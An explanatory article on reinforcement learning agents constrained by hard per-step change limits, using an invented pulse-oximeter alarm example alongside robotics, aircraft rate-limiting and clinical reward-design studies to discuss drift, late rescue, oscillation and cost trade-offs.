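# Safe reinforcement learning with hard limits on the size of each change

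## How a learning agent adjusts a setting, and what a change limit is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Often the action is a value for an adjustable quantity, called the controlled setting, such as the dose from an infusion pump, the angle of a robot's joint, or the reading at which a patient monitor sounds its alarm. A change limit, δ, is the largest amount by which the controlled setting may change from one step to the next.

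Control engineers use such limits with or without a learning agent. According to *Control Output Rate Limiting*, a help page for control software from the instrument maker NI, sudden changes in a controller's output can be dangerous, wear out actuators (the motors and valves that carry out commands) and cause sudden large demands for power. If a command asks a robot's joint to move too far in one step, the hardware may silently discard it, trip its overcurrent protection or suffer permanent damage, as Liao, Yu and Yang (2026) explain in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*. An abrupt change in the dose of a drug that acts within minutes, such as one that raises blood pressure, soon causes an abrupt change in the patient. Hospital staff also have to follow what a device is doing, and a sudden jump in a threshold between two visits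 to the bedside takes them by surprise.

### An oxygen alarm

This example is invented and is not clinical advice. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. A monitor sounds an alarm when the reading falls below a threshold, which an agent may change once an hour. The threshold starts at 90%, must stay between 85% and 92%, and may move by at most 1 percentage point an hour.

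An alarm with a higher threshold sounds earlier, because a falling reading passes 92% before 90%. It also sounds more often, because some dips stop at 91%. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, from a newborn unit in Kenya, cites earlier findings that a change of 2% in the lower threshold could cut the alarm burden by up to half, and that lowering it from 90% to 85% can cut alarms by 75%. In *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry*, which covers twenty infants with a chronic lung disease, the estimated median was 23.1 alarms per eight hours at the hospital's usual home settings (a limit of 90% and no delay before the alarm). Lower limits went with fewer alarms at every delay. These effects may well differ in size in adults.

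There is evidence that, in adults, alarm rules that fire more often also fire earlier. In *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022) applied three sets of alarm rules to the recorded vital signs of 76 patients receiving hospital-type care at home. When readings came at least hourly, the rules that fired most often also fired earliest. However, the study measured earliness as the time from the first alarm in a four-hour window to the end of that window, so the comparison does not show whether the extra time came before a real deterioration. The rule sets also differed in more than their oxygen thresholds.

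One reason to let the threshold change is that the same number works well in one place and badly in another. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* defends a 90% threshold for operating rooms and intensive care, where an anaesthetist stands ready and the alarm leaves time to act. When continuous oximetry spread to general wards from 1999, the same threshold caused many false alarms when patients moved, and many true alarms for pauses in breathing during sleep that corrected themselves.

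### State, action, reward and critic

At each step $t$ (here, each hour), the agent receives a state $s_t$, which contains the recent readings and alarms, the current threshold, and perhaps the patient's age and diagnosis. It then chooses an action $a_t$, the threshold for the next hour. The environment (here, the patient, monitor and ward together) moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, stress that the agent learns this rule rather than just a good sequence of actions. One policy can therefore raise the threshold for one patient and lower it for another.

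In most medical uses, the action is a treatment. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives a reward if the patient's condition improves after the intervention and a penalty if it worsens or stays the same. Changing an alarm threshold doesn't treat the patient, so the reward has to depend on how well the alarms matched what happened to the patient. The designer must therefore set penalties for missed events (real deteriorations with no warning) and false alarms.

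The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of present and later rewards, in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives a rule of thumb that γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about twenty steps. That is about two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and about twenty hours for the hourly alarm agent.

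Researchers usually model the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process. The name carries an assumption: the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, and how the agent got there adds nothing. A change limit makes a demand on the state for this reason. Suppose two patients have identical readings, but one monitor stands at 86% and the other at 92%. The first agent may choose anything from 85% to 87%, the second anything from 91% to 92%. If the state left out the present threshold, the two cases would look the same to the agent although different choices were open to it. Liao and colleagues therefore add the previous action to the state and let the policy act on the pair $(s_t, a_{t-1})$. (A patient's readings never reveal the whole of the patient's condition, so even then the Markov assumption is an approximation.)

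Many current methods divide the learning between an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward of an action in a given state. After each step, the learning algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It uses the difference, called the temporal-difference error, to correct the critic. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the actor also uses this error to improve the policy. If the agent raises the threshold to 91% and the next hour goes better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to do the same in similar states.

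### The new setting or the change

An agent can output either the new threshold ("91%") or the change ("up 1 point"). Roboticists call these absolute and delta actions. In the delta form, the new setting is the previous setting plus the change, $a_t = a_{t-1} + \Delta_t$. As long as the state includes the previous setting, both forms can express the same behaviours, so the choice between them matters for how easily an agent learns and how its errors behave.

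The largest comparison comes from imitation learning, where a robot learns from demonstrations rather than reward. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 models and ran them more than 13,000 times on real robots. On the single-arm tasks, delta actions raised the average progress score by between 11 and 21 points in all four set-ups they compared. However, errors can add up. When a model predicts several moves at once, each relative to the one before, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of moves. Defining every move relative to the robot's position at the start of the batch removes that growth, and did about 10% better on average in their experiments. The advantage of delta actions may not carry over to learning by trial and error. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), on exploration for dexterous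 robot hands, reports that delta actions did about as well as absolute ones under one test protocol and fell well behind under another.

A robot's joint may lag behind its command, but a monitor stores its alarm threshold exactly. A biased policy can still make the threshold drift. If an agent adds 0.2 points too much every hour and never corrects itself, the threshold rises from 90% to its ceiling of 92% in ten hours.

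A change limit is a separate bound on the change $\Delta_t$. An agent that outputs changes does not automatically obey such a limit, because the sum above allows $\Delta_t$ to be 7. A designer can impose the same bound on an agent that outputs the new setting directly.

### The change limit and the range limit

For a single setting the change limit is the condition

$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \delta \quad \text{for every step } t \ge 1.$$

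The range limit is the pair of lowest and highest values that the setting may ever take, $a_{\min} \le a_t \le a_{\max}$. Together they leave the agent an interval from which to choose:

$$\max(a_{\min},\, a_{t-1}-\delta) \;\le\; a_t \;\le\; \min(a_{\max},\, a_{t-1}+\delta).$$

In the alarm example, δ is 1, $a_{\min}$ is 85 and $a_{\max}$ is 92. From 90%, the agent may choose any setting between 89% and 91%. From 91.5%, it may choose any setting between 90.5% and 92%, because the setting can't exceed $a_{\max}$. The allowed interval moves with the setting, so a value the agent can't choose now may be allowed two hours later.

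The first step has no previous setting to measure the change from, so someone has to supply one. The rate limiter in NI's software has an input for this. The designer also has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority if the change limit and the range limit conflict. For example, if a nurse had set the threshold to 94% by hand before the agent took over, the change limit would require at least 93% and the range limit at most 92%.

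How fast a setting can change also depends on the length of a step. NI's limiter multiplies a rate per minute by the cycle time of the control loop to get the change limit for one step. An agent with δ = 1 point that acted every fifteen minutes could move the threshold by 4 points in an hour. To limit the change to 1 point an hour, δ would have to be 0.25.

When an agent adjusts several settings, each has its own limit, $|a_t^i - a_{t-1}^i| \le \delta^i$ for the $i$-th one. A monitor that also adjusted a pulse alarm would need separate limits because a percentage point of saturation and a heartbeat per minute are not comparable quantities. Robots need separate limits even when every setting is a joint position. According to Liao and colleagues, the hips of the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, can move at 2.2 times the rate of its ankles, and on some industrial arms the joints near the base can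 move more than five times as fast as those near the tip.

The allowed combinations of settings form a box around the present position, and each setting's limit determines the length of one side. A single limit for all the settings would have to be the smallest one, which would exclude much of the box. For example, one of the simulated robots in the same paper has four joints with a limit of 0.2 and four with a limit of 0.5. A common limit of 0.2 would leave $(0.2/0.5)^4$, or about 2.6%, of the box's volume.

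### What makes a constraint hard

A constraint is hard if it must hold at every step, including the steps during which the agent is still learning. Much research on safe reinforcement learning works with something weaker. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write a safety constraint. One of the most popular puts a ceiling ξ on the expected total of some cost $c$, while a much stricter one requires the cost to stay under the ceiling at every step with probability 1:

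$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{P}\big[c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big] = 1 \ \text{ for every } t.$$

If the cost is the size of the latest change and ξ is δ, the second condition is the change limit. The first is an average-cost constraint, which limits the expected total or average cost, so single steps may exceed the limit. Suppose the alarm agent had to keep its average change to at most 1 point an hour over a day. It could leave the threshold at 85% for 23 hours and then jump to 92%, for an average of 0.29 points an hour. The expectation is also taken over many patients, so small changes for most of them can offset large changes for a few. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that even the best policy under such a constraint can satisfy it while individual runs violate the limit.

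Average-cost constraints suit some problems. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out, where using some energy is fine as long as the total stays low. For cases like a collision with a person, the paper requires the expected cost to be zero. Because a cost can never be negative, an average of zero rules out any violation. However, this requirement applies only to the finished policy, and the paper assumes that training happens in simulation or in a controlled environment where violations do no harm, so an agent that kept learning at the bedside would need a stronger guarantee.

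A change limit is unusually easy to enforce as a hard limit because it depends on only two numbers, the current setting and the proposed one, and the software has both before it makes the change. A monitor can check that a new threshold of 91 is within 1 of the current 90 before applying it, but it can't check in advance whether the patient's saturation will stay above 88% over the next hour. Bloor and colleagues make a similar distinction in their general statement of the control problem, in which the controller's inputs must lie in an allowed set at every step, while the state of the plant, which disturbances also affect, need only stay within bounds with high probability. A program can therefore enforce the change limit from the first hour of training, when the agent's choices are still close to random. The simplest way is to replace any setting outside the allowed interval with the nearest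 one inside it.

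## What a change limit guarantees, and how large it should be

A change limit guarantees that after $n$ steps the setting lies within $n\delta$ of where it started. This holds however badly the agent has learned, because $n$ changes of at most $\delta$ can't add up to more than $n\delta$. In the alarm example, where $\delta$ is 1 point an hour, a nurse who reads the threshold at noon knows it will be at most 4 points away at four o'clock. The limit gives people time to notice a bad trend and step in, but it doesn't guarantee that any setting along the way is good.

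A robot can stay within its limits and still fall often. Liao and colleagues trained a simulated H1 humanoid to walk over rough ground, with joint limits from the manufacturer's specifications. All six methods they compared kept every joint within its limit at every step, but the robot fell in 48.7% of test episodes under the best method and in all of them under the worst. A different humanoid, on flat ground, fell in only 0.3% of episodes under the method that did best on the H1. Liao and colleagues attribute the H1's falls to the terrain, but they report no run without limits, so the limits themselves may have caused some of the falls.

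### Limits that look similar

Several other limits also keep something from moving too far or too fast. Each leaves a different gap, as the oxygen alarm shows.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Change limit | The difference between one setting and the next | A slide from 90% to 85% over five hours |
| Range limit | The setting itself | A jump from 85% to 92% in one hour |
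| Cumulative budget | Movement over a longer period, such as 3 points a day | All 3 points in the same hour |
| Limit on the resulting state | What happens next, such as the number of alarms in the following hour | A jump of any size, if the forecast looks good |
| Limit on policy updates | The difference between the policy before and after a round of training | A 7-point jump that the old policy also made |
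| Limit on required adaptation | How much the agent must relearn when conditions change | A jump of any size while conditions stay the same |

A cumulative budget can limit total movement or net movement. With a budget of 4 points of total movement a day, an agent that alternates between 90% and 91% every hour uses up the budget in four hours. It then can't change the threshold again until the next day, even though the threshold has never been more than a point from where it started. A budget for net movement could instead keep the threshold within 2 points of the value that a clinician last confirmed. Software can enforce either budget at every step. A budget that limits only the expected total is an average-cost constraint, and single days may exceed it.

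A limit on the resulting state deals with small changes that have large effects. If a patient's saturation stays at 91.5% all night, raising the alarm threshold from 91% to 92%, which the change limit allows, makes a silent monitor sound continuously. To catch this, a program has to forecast the effect of the change, as a shield does.

Limits on policy updates apply during training. Trust-region methods keep each new version of the policy close to the last one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, does something similar by clipping the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing an action to the old policy's. This removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a policy jumps from 85% to 92% in 10% of the cases where the ward is quiet. If the ratio stays in the band, the updated policy makes the same jump in 8%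 to 12% of those cases. Liao and colleagues point out that PPO by itself lets actions exceed physical limits during training.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) is about how fast a learner can regain safe behaviour after its surroundings change. An alarm agent would face this problem if its ward switched from surgical patients to patients with lung disease. The method condenses recent experience into a point in a learned space and forecasts the distance $A_t$ that the point will move over a short horizon. It also uses training runs to derive a threshold $C$ for the shifts from which the agent recovered in time. When $A_t/C$ exceeds 1, the method makes a shield stricter about the predicted risk of each action and adds a penalty for risky actions to the reward. Despite what the title may suggest, the method does not limit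 how far one action may differ from the one before.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car that merges into traffic, where the traffic pattern had a 50% chance of switching at each step. Over the 1,000 steps after a switch, the car was in or near a collision in 6.9% of steps with no protection, 5.1% with the shield alone and 4.4% with the shield and the penalty. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a switch, the shield did better alone (3.1%) than with the penalty (4.0%). Each window contains hundreds of other switches, so the figures describe driving in constantly changing traffic better than recovery from a single change. The paper does not fully report how well the car did its task. Unlike a change limit, the method also needs risk estimates to support its guarantee, because replacing an action lowers the predicted risk only if those estimates rank the actions correctly.

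### Why the agent must see the previous setting

Suppose two patients are in the same state, with the same readings and history, but one is receiving a drug at a dose of 0.1 and the other at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change limit δ is 0.2, the next dose can be anything from 0 to 0.3 for the first patient and from 0.6 to 1 for the second. If the ideal dose in this state is 0.5 and doses nearer to it are better, the best allowed doses are 0.3 for the first patient and 0.6 for the second. A policy based only on the state must give both patients the same dose, which will always break the limit for at least one of them, and a dose such as 0.45 breaks it for both.

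The patients still satisfy the Markov assumption, but the agent's options depend on the past. Liao and colleagues therefore add the previous action to the state and prove that this restores the Markov property. The enlarged state is $\tilde s_t = (s_t, a_{t-1})$, and one step later it is $(s_{t+1}, a_t)$. The probabilities of $s_{t+1}$ depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and $a_t$ is the action just taken, so nothing earlier matters. They also show that, under standard technical conditions such as bounded rewards, the enlarged problem has a unique optimal value function, so standard learning algorithms can work with it.

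The value of a state now depends on the dose already running:

$$V(s_t, a_{t-1}) = \max_{|a - a_{t-1}| \le \delta} Q(s_t, a),$$

where the maximum also respects the range limit. The patient on 0.1 is badly placed if the state suddenly calls for 0.9, and an agent that sees the previous dose can learn to avoid getting into that position. The critic can manage with less information than the actor. Once the critic knows the state and the dose actually given, the dose before that has no further effect on the future, unless the reward charges for the size of the change. In every case, the stored value must be the executed setting. If a nurse changes the dose by hand, the agent must receive the nurse's value, because the next change starts from there.

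### Drift and late rescue

With δ at 1 point, an agent can lower the oxygen threshold from 90% to 85% in five permitted steps. It may well have a reason to, because each cut makes the ward quieter immediately, while a missed event may not happen for weeks. A change limit can't detect this drift because it compares each setting only with the previous one. Stopping the drift requires a fixed reference point, such as the 85% floor of the range limit or the value a clinician last confirmed.

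Late rescue is the opposite problem. If the setting is $g$ away from where it needs to be, closing the gap takes at least $g/\delta$ steps, rounded up:

$$n \ge \lceil g/\delta \rceil.$$

Raising the threshold from 85% to 92% takes seven hours. Raising the dose from 0.1 to 0.8 with δ = 0.2 takes four steps, because 0.7/0.2 is 3.5, which rounds up to 4. An agent can shorten the wait by keeping the setting close to the one needed in an emergency, but then the setting is worse in ordinary hours. A designer can also let staff make larger changes by hand.

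A designer can calculate how small δ must be to limit drift and how large it must be to allow late rescue. Suppose nurses check the threshold every four hours and don't want it to fall by more than 2 points between checks. Then δ can be at most 0.5. If some patients also need the threshold to rise 5 points within two hours of the first warning sign, δ must be at least 2.5, so no single value meets both requirements.

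### Oscillation

A limit can also make a setting swing back and forth by delaying the agent's corrections. Suppose an agent requests a setting that follows a sine wave with amplitude $A$ and angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the number of steps in a full cycle. At its steepest, the wave changes by $A\omega$ per step, so a limit of $R$ per step restricts it when $A\omega$ exceeds $R$. For example, a wave with an amplitude of 4 and a 12-step cycle has an ω of about 0.52, so it changes by up to about 2.1 per step. If the limit is 1, the executed setting climbs by 1 per step until the falling request meets it, then falls by 1 per step until the rising request meets it. The executed setting traces a triangle wave with a smaller amplitude and later peaks than the request.

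Aircraft engineers have studied this effect since the 1950s, because the motors that move an aircraft's control surfaces have a maximum speed. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, give formulas for the triangle wave. The ratio of its height to the height of the request, $K$, and the lag between their peaks, Δφ, are

$$K = \frac{\pi}{2}\,\frac{R}{A\omega}, \qquad \Delta\varphi = \arccos K.$$

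In the example, $K$ is 0.75, so the setting swings by ±3 and lags by 41 degrees of the cycle, or about 1.4 steps. With a limit of 0.5, it swings by ±1.5 and lags by 68 degrees, or about 2.3 steps. The same formulas apply whether software or a slow motor imposes the limit.

The delay can destabilise feedback. Suppose an agent raises the dose of a drug when blood pressure is low. After a very high request, the dose may still be rising when the pressure has already recovered, so the pressure overshoots. The agent then requests a lower dose, but this change also takes effect late. Every feedback loop can tolerate some extra lag, called its phase margin, and rate limiting reduces this margin.

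The X-15, an American research aircraft, made its first flight in June 1959. It was an unpowered glide, and just before landing the nose began to pitch severely up and down. The horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that controls pitch, could move at no more than 15 degrees per second. The aircraft would have passed standard linear criteria, which leave out such limits. Klyde and Mitchell calculated the effect of the limit at the frequency of the oscillation, 3.3 radians per second. A movement of ±3 degrees needs only about 10 degrees per second, so the limit has no effect. At ±6 degrees, the limit adds little lag. At ±9 degrees or more, the lag is large enough to make the aircraft clearly prone to oscillate.

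Tests with small movements would therefore have missed the problem. An agent that adjusts a drug dose could also pass its tests misleadingly. The limit adds no delay while the patient is stable and the agent's dose changes are small, but it does when the patient is unstable and the agent tries to make large ones.

Rate limiting was also involved in oscillations that damaged a YF-22 fighter and destroyed two JAS-39s. However, Klyde and Mitchell caution that it can either trigger an oscillation or result from one, and that severe rate limiting sometimes occurs without any oscillation. In flight tests at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in 1997, one very responsive configuration flew better with a limit of 20 degrees per second because the limit softened its abrupt first response. The pilot rated it 2 with the limit and 4 without it, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

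A learning agent has an advantage over those pilots if it trains with the limit in place and sees the previous setting, because it can learn to start its corrections earlier. An agent that first encounters the limit after training is in a position more like the pilots'. The danger also depends on how strongly the setting affects the readings. A drug dose acts directly on blood pressure, while an alarm threshold affects oxygen saturation only through what the staff do. Even so, a threshold can oscillate if the agent lowers it after a noisy hour and raises it after a quiet one.

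### Where a value for δ comes from

For a machine, a designer can start from the data sheet. Liao and colleagues multiply each joint's maximum speed by the length of a time step and a safety factor η:

$$\delta^i = v^i_{\max} \times \Delta t \times \eta.$$

With their time step of 0.02 seconds and a safety factor of 0.8, a joint that can turn at 10 radians per second would get a limit of 0.16 radians per step. This method yields the largest change the machine can carry out safely. An infusion pump can usually deliver a much larger jump in dose than a patient can tolerate, so in medicine the hardware sets only an upper bound on the limit.

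Tight limits reduce performance much more on some tasks than on others. The same paper compares simulated robots trained with a limit of 1.0 on every joint and with limits of 0.2 on some joints and 0.5 on the rest. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, the tighter limits reduced the method's average return by 28% for a two-legged runner and by 6% for a one-legged hopper, though the hopper's loss was smaller than the variation between runs. Running needs large joint movements, which may explain the difference.

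The paper also reports how much of each limit the robots used, measured as the average size of a change divided by δ. Under the tight limits, the runner used 63% and the hopper 46%. If an agent's figure is close to 100%, the limit is probably restricting it. A low figure is harder to interpret because the average can hide a rare but necessary large change. For example, an alarm agent that leaves the threshold alone for 23 hours and then needs the full δ has an average near 4%. If a designer tightened the limit because of that average, the agent could no longer make the full change it needed.

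A designer can also base δ on expert practice. Protocols for drug infusions often limit how much a nurse may change the rate at one time and set how long to wait before the next change. The first number can serve as δ and the second as the time step. Nurses following these protocols are expected to look at the patient before each change, which an agent doesn't do, so an agent may need a smaller δ. Where no protocol exists, the designer can ask clinicians for the largest change they would make without a second opinion.

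A designer can also set δ from recorded behaviour, for example at a value that covers 99% of the changes staff have made. The excluded 1% is likely to contain many emergencies, when late rescue does the most harm, so it is worth checking the largest changes one by one before leaving them out. Records also reflect habit, so if staff on a ward rarely adjust the alarm thresholds, a δ based on their records will be close to zero, even if they should have adjusted them more.

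### When the time step changes

The size of a recorded change also depends on how researchers process the record. Clinicians act at irregular times, but researchers often average the data over equal intervals, which is called binning. Suppose an insulin infusion runs at 2 units an hour. One hour into a four-hour interval, a nurse raises it to 6, and two hours later returns it to 2. The average for the interval is 4, so the binned record shows a rise of 2 and a fall of 2, where the nurse made changes of 4. If the nurse instead raises the rate by 1 unit at the start of each hour, from 2 to 6, the average is 4.5, and the record shows a rise of 2.5, where the nurse made changes of 1. A δ based on such a record could be half the size of the changes staff made, or more than twice as large.

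Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often binning reverses cause and effect in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for pairs in which staff changed the insulin after a high or low glucose reading. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one, so even with one-hour intervals, most readings fell in the same interval as the response. The recommended way to bin such data matches each action with the readings from the interval before. Binning therefore reversed the order in more than 70% of the pairs, so that a glucose spike appeared to follow the extra insulin it had prompted.

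The study also included a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. Agents learned from a fixed set of past decisions, made at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Those that trained on data binned into four-hour intervals did worse than the policy that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than agents that trained on the original timings. The standard way of evaluating an agent on past data missed this, because on binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. The intervals were unrelated to the patients' condition, whereas in a hospital they would be related to it, so the size of the effect may differ there. However, binning is common. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had resampled their data.

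The trial included no change limit, but it shows why a limit must match the real time between decisions. Some agents trained on data that split each decision into ten-minute steps. According to the paper, such agents learn to act as if they can adjust often, and do harm when an action lasts much longer than intended. A change limit set for ten-minute steps would make this worse, because if the next decision came after two hours, the setting could move only one-twelfth as fast as the designer had planned.

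When the intervals vary, a designer can express the limit as a rate $R$ and multiply it by the time since the last decision, $\Delta t_k$. The product needs a ceiling, since otherwise an alarm agent that had been offline for seven hours could move the threshold by 7 points when it came back:

$$|a_k - a_{k-1}| \le \min(R\,\Delta t_k,\ \delta_{\max}).$$

The agent must then see the elapsed time as well as the previous setting, because its options depend on both. Discounting should also depend on elapsed time. Frost and colleagues discount by $\gamma^{\Delta t}$, so a reward two hours away counts the same whether the agent makes one decision in that time or twelve.

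Shorter steps can cause rounding problems. For an agent that acts every fifteen minutes, a limit of 1 point an hour becomes 0.25 points a step. If the monitor accepts only whole percentages, the threshold can never move. The designer can avoid this by allowing at most one change of 1 point in any four consecutive steps.

### Different limits for up and down

A designer can set separate limits for increases and decreases:

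$$-\delta_{\text{down}} \le a_t - a_{t-1} \le \delta_{\text{up}}.$$

For the oxygen alarm, separate limits on lowering and raising the threshold resolve the conflict between drift and late rescue. Lowering the threshold risks missed events, and raising it risks false alarms. With $\delta_{\text{down}} = 0.5$ and $\delta_{\text{up}} = 2.5$, the threshold can fall by at most 2 points between checks four hours apart and can rise by 5 points in two hours. The slide from 90% to 85% now takes ten hours instead of five.

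Unequal limits tend to push the setting in the direction in which it can change faster. If the agent raises the threshold by 2.5 points after one misleading reading, it needs five hours to undo this, and the monitor sounds more often in the meantime. If a misleading reading causes such a rise every few hours, the threshold will be near the top of its range most of the time. An agent with a low $\delta_{\text{down}}$ should therefore be slower to raise the threshold than one that can reverse a mistake at once, and it can learn this if it trains under the same limits.

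The direction that needs the tighter limit depends on the setting. Too much insulin can quickly cause dangerously low blood glucose, so an insulin agent should be able to cut the dose faster than it raises it. Frost and colleagues found that staff responded sooner to low readings than to high ones, which is consistent with this, although they measured how soon staff responded and not how large the response was. With a drug that raises blood pressure, a sudden change in either direction is dangerous, so both limits must be tight. For the alarm, the right gap between the two limits depends on how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm.

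## Weighing missed events against false alarms in the reward

The reward for an alarm agent needs a price for a missed event and a price for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor must decide once whether to warn about a patient, and let $p$ be the probability that the patient is really deteriorating. If the monitor stays silent, the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. If it warns, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Warning is cheaper when

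$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed event, the cut-off for issuing a warning is a risk of 1/51, or about 2%. At that risk, 50 of every 51 warnings are false, and their total penalty equals the penalty for missing the one real event. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so penalties of 2 and 100 give the same cut-off.

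The rule can also turn a risk threshold into a ratio of harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that if a man would accept a biopsy for prostate cancer at a risk of 20% but not below, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital that can't say how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm can therefore ask its clinicians at what risk they would want a warning.

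An oxygen alarm's threshold is a saturation level rather than a probability, but the same reasoning applies to each percentage point. If the penalty for a missed event is 50 times the penalty for a false alarm, raising the threshold from 90% to 91% improves the expected reward when more than one in 51 of the added alarms catches a real event that the monitor would otherwise have missed.

### What the rule assumes

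The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a version without this assumption, in which only differences in cost matter:

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}} - C_{\text{quiet}}}{(C_{\text{false}} - C_{\text{quiet}}) + (C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{caught}})}.$$

Here $C_{\text{quiet}}$ is the cost of correct silence and $C_{\text{caught}}$ the cost of an event the monitor catches. If a deterioration still costs 30 when staff get a warning, the warning saves 20 instead of 50, and the cut-off rises from 2% to 4.8%. A warning that comes too late to help saves nothing, so the cut-off is 100%.

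Elkan also found an accounting error in a published dataset on bank loans. Its cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same. The error doesn't change the cut-off for a single loan, which is a 1 in 6 risk of default either way, but it makes the totals wrong. A reinforcement learning agent maximises totals, so such an error can distort what it learns when its actions affect which cases come later. Alarm records can cause a similar problem. If an early alarm lets staff prevent a deterioration, the record shows an alarm and no event, and a carelessly designed reward counts the alarm as false.

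*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that a single cut-off also requires the penalties to be the same for every patient. If a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a missed event has a penalty of 200 for a frail patient and 20 for a robust one, the cut-offs are 0.5% and 4.8%. An agent can learn this difference if the state describes the patient and the reward uses the right penalties for that patient.

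Another assumption is that one decision doesn't affect the consequences of the next. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) separates independent decisions from those made under a fixed quota. If a nurse can answer only three alarms an hour, the monitor should pick the three patients at highest risk, even if ten are above the cut-off. Alarm fatigue also violates the assumption, because staff respond less to an alarm after many false ones.

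*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) accounts for a human operator's limited attention when scoring an agent that runs a simulated electricity grid. Each alarm uses one unit of the operator's attention, and the operator never has more than three units. The agent earns up to 100 points for a well-timed alarm before a blackout and loses 200 for a blackout without a valid alarm. Alarms don't count if they come more than an hour before the blackout or in the last ten minutes, when the operator has no time to study the problem.

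As *To do or not to do* (2021) notes, $p$ must be a real probability, not just a risk score that ranks patients correctly. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tests a model that uses a wearable sensor to detect when someone is getting out of bed. With a cut-off of 20%, the model caught 94.1% of the relevant stretches of data and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour. With a cut-off of 70%, it caught 87.0% and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. Its probabilities were accurate on average, but for the lowest tenth of predictions, it gave a rate of 0.05% when the true rate was 0.09%. Such errors matter most when a miss is so harmful that the cut-off is close to zero.

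### Too little treatment and too much

A treatment agent can also err by treating too little or too much. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated patients for testing such agents. In one version the patients have dangerously low blood pressure, and the agent sets their fluids, oxygen and dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is highest when mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is between 65 and 80 mmHg. It falls on either side of that range, because a reward that kept rising with pressure would teach the agent to give the maximum dose.

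The benchmark also has a separate safety cost with four parts. One part charges for drug-induced high blood pressure, and another for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen:

$$c_{\text{hyper}} = \min\!\Big(2, \max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{\text{MAP}-85}{10}\Big)\Big), \qquad c_{\text{lac}} = \min\!\Big(2, \max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{\text{Lac}-2}{2}\Big)\Big).$$

A pressure of 95 mmHg therefore has a penalty of 1, the same as a lactate level of 4 mmol/L. If a higher dose raised the pressure from 90 to 95 and lowered lactate from 4 to 2.5, the total penalty would fall by 0.25. The two penalties don't correspond exactly to undertreatment and overtreatment, since too much vasopressor can also raise lactate by reducing the blood supply to the gut.

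Because the safety cost and the pressure part of the reward are both capped, neither gets worse above 105 mmHg. Only the penalty on the dose discourages the agent from pushing the pressure to 130 mmHg.

The remaining parts penalize low urine output and low blood oxygen. The learning algorithm keeps the expected total at or below 0.8 by adjusting a multiplier that weights the safety cost. The constraint applies to the average cost, so one hour at a cost of 4 followed by four hours at 0 would just meet it.

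Averages can also hide both errors at once. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on a model of the whole patient population and tested it on ten new simulated patients. With fixed intervals between decisions, the mean pressure was 78 mmHg, inside the target zone, yet pressure was at or above 65 mmHg only 53% of the time. Pressure was far too low in some patients and far too high in others.

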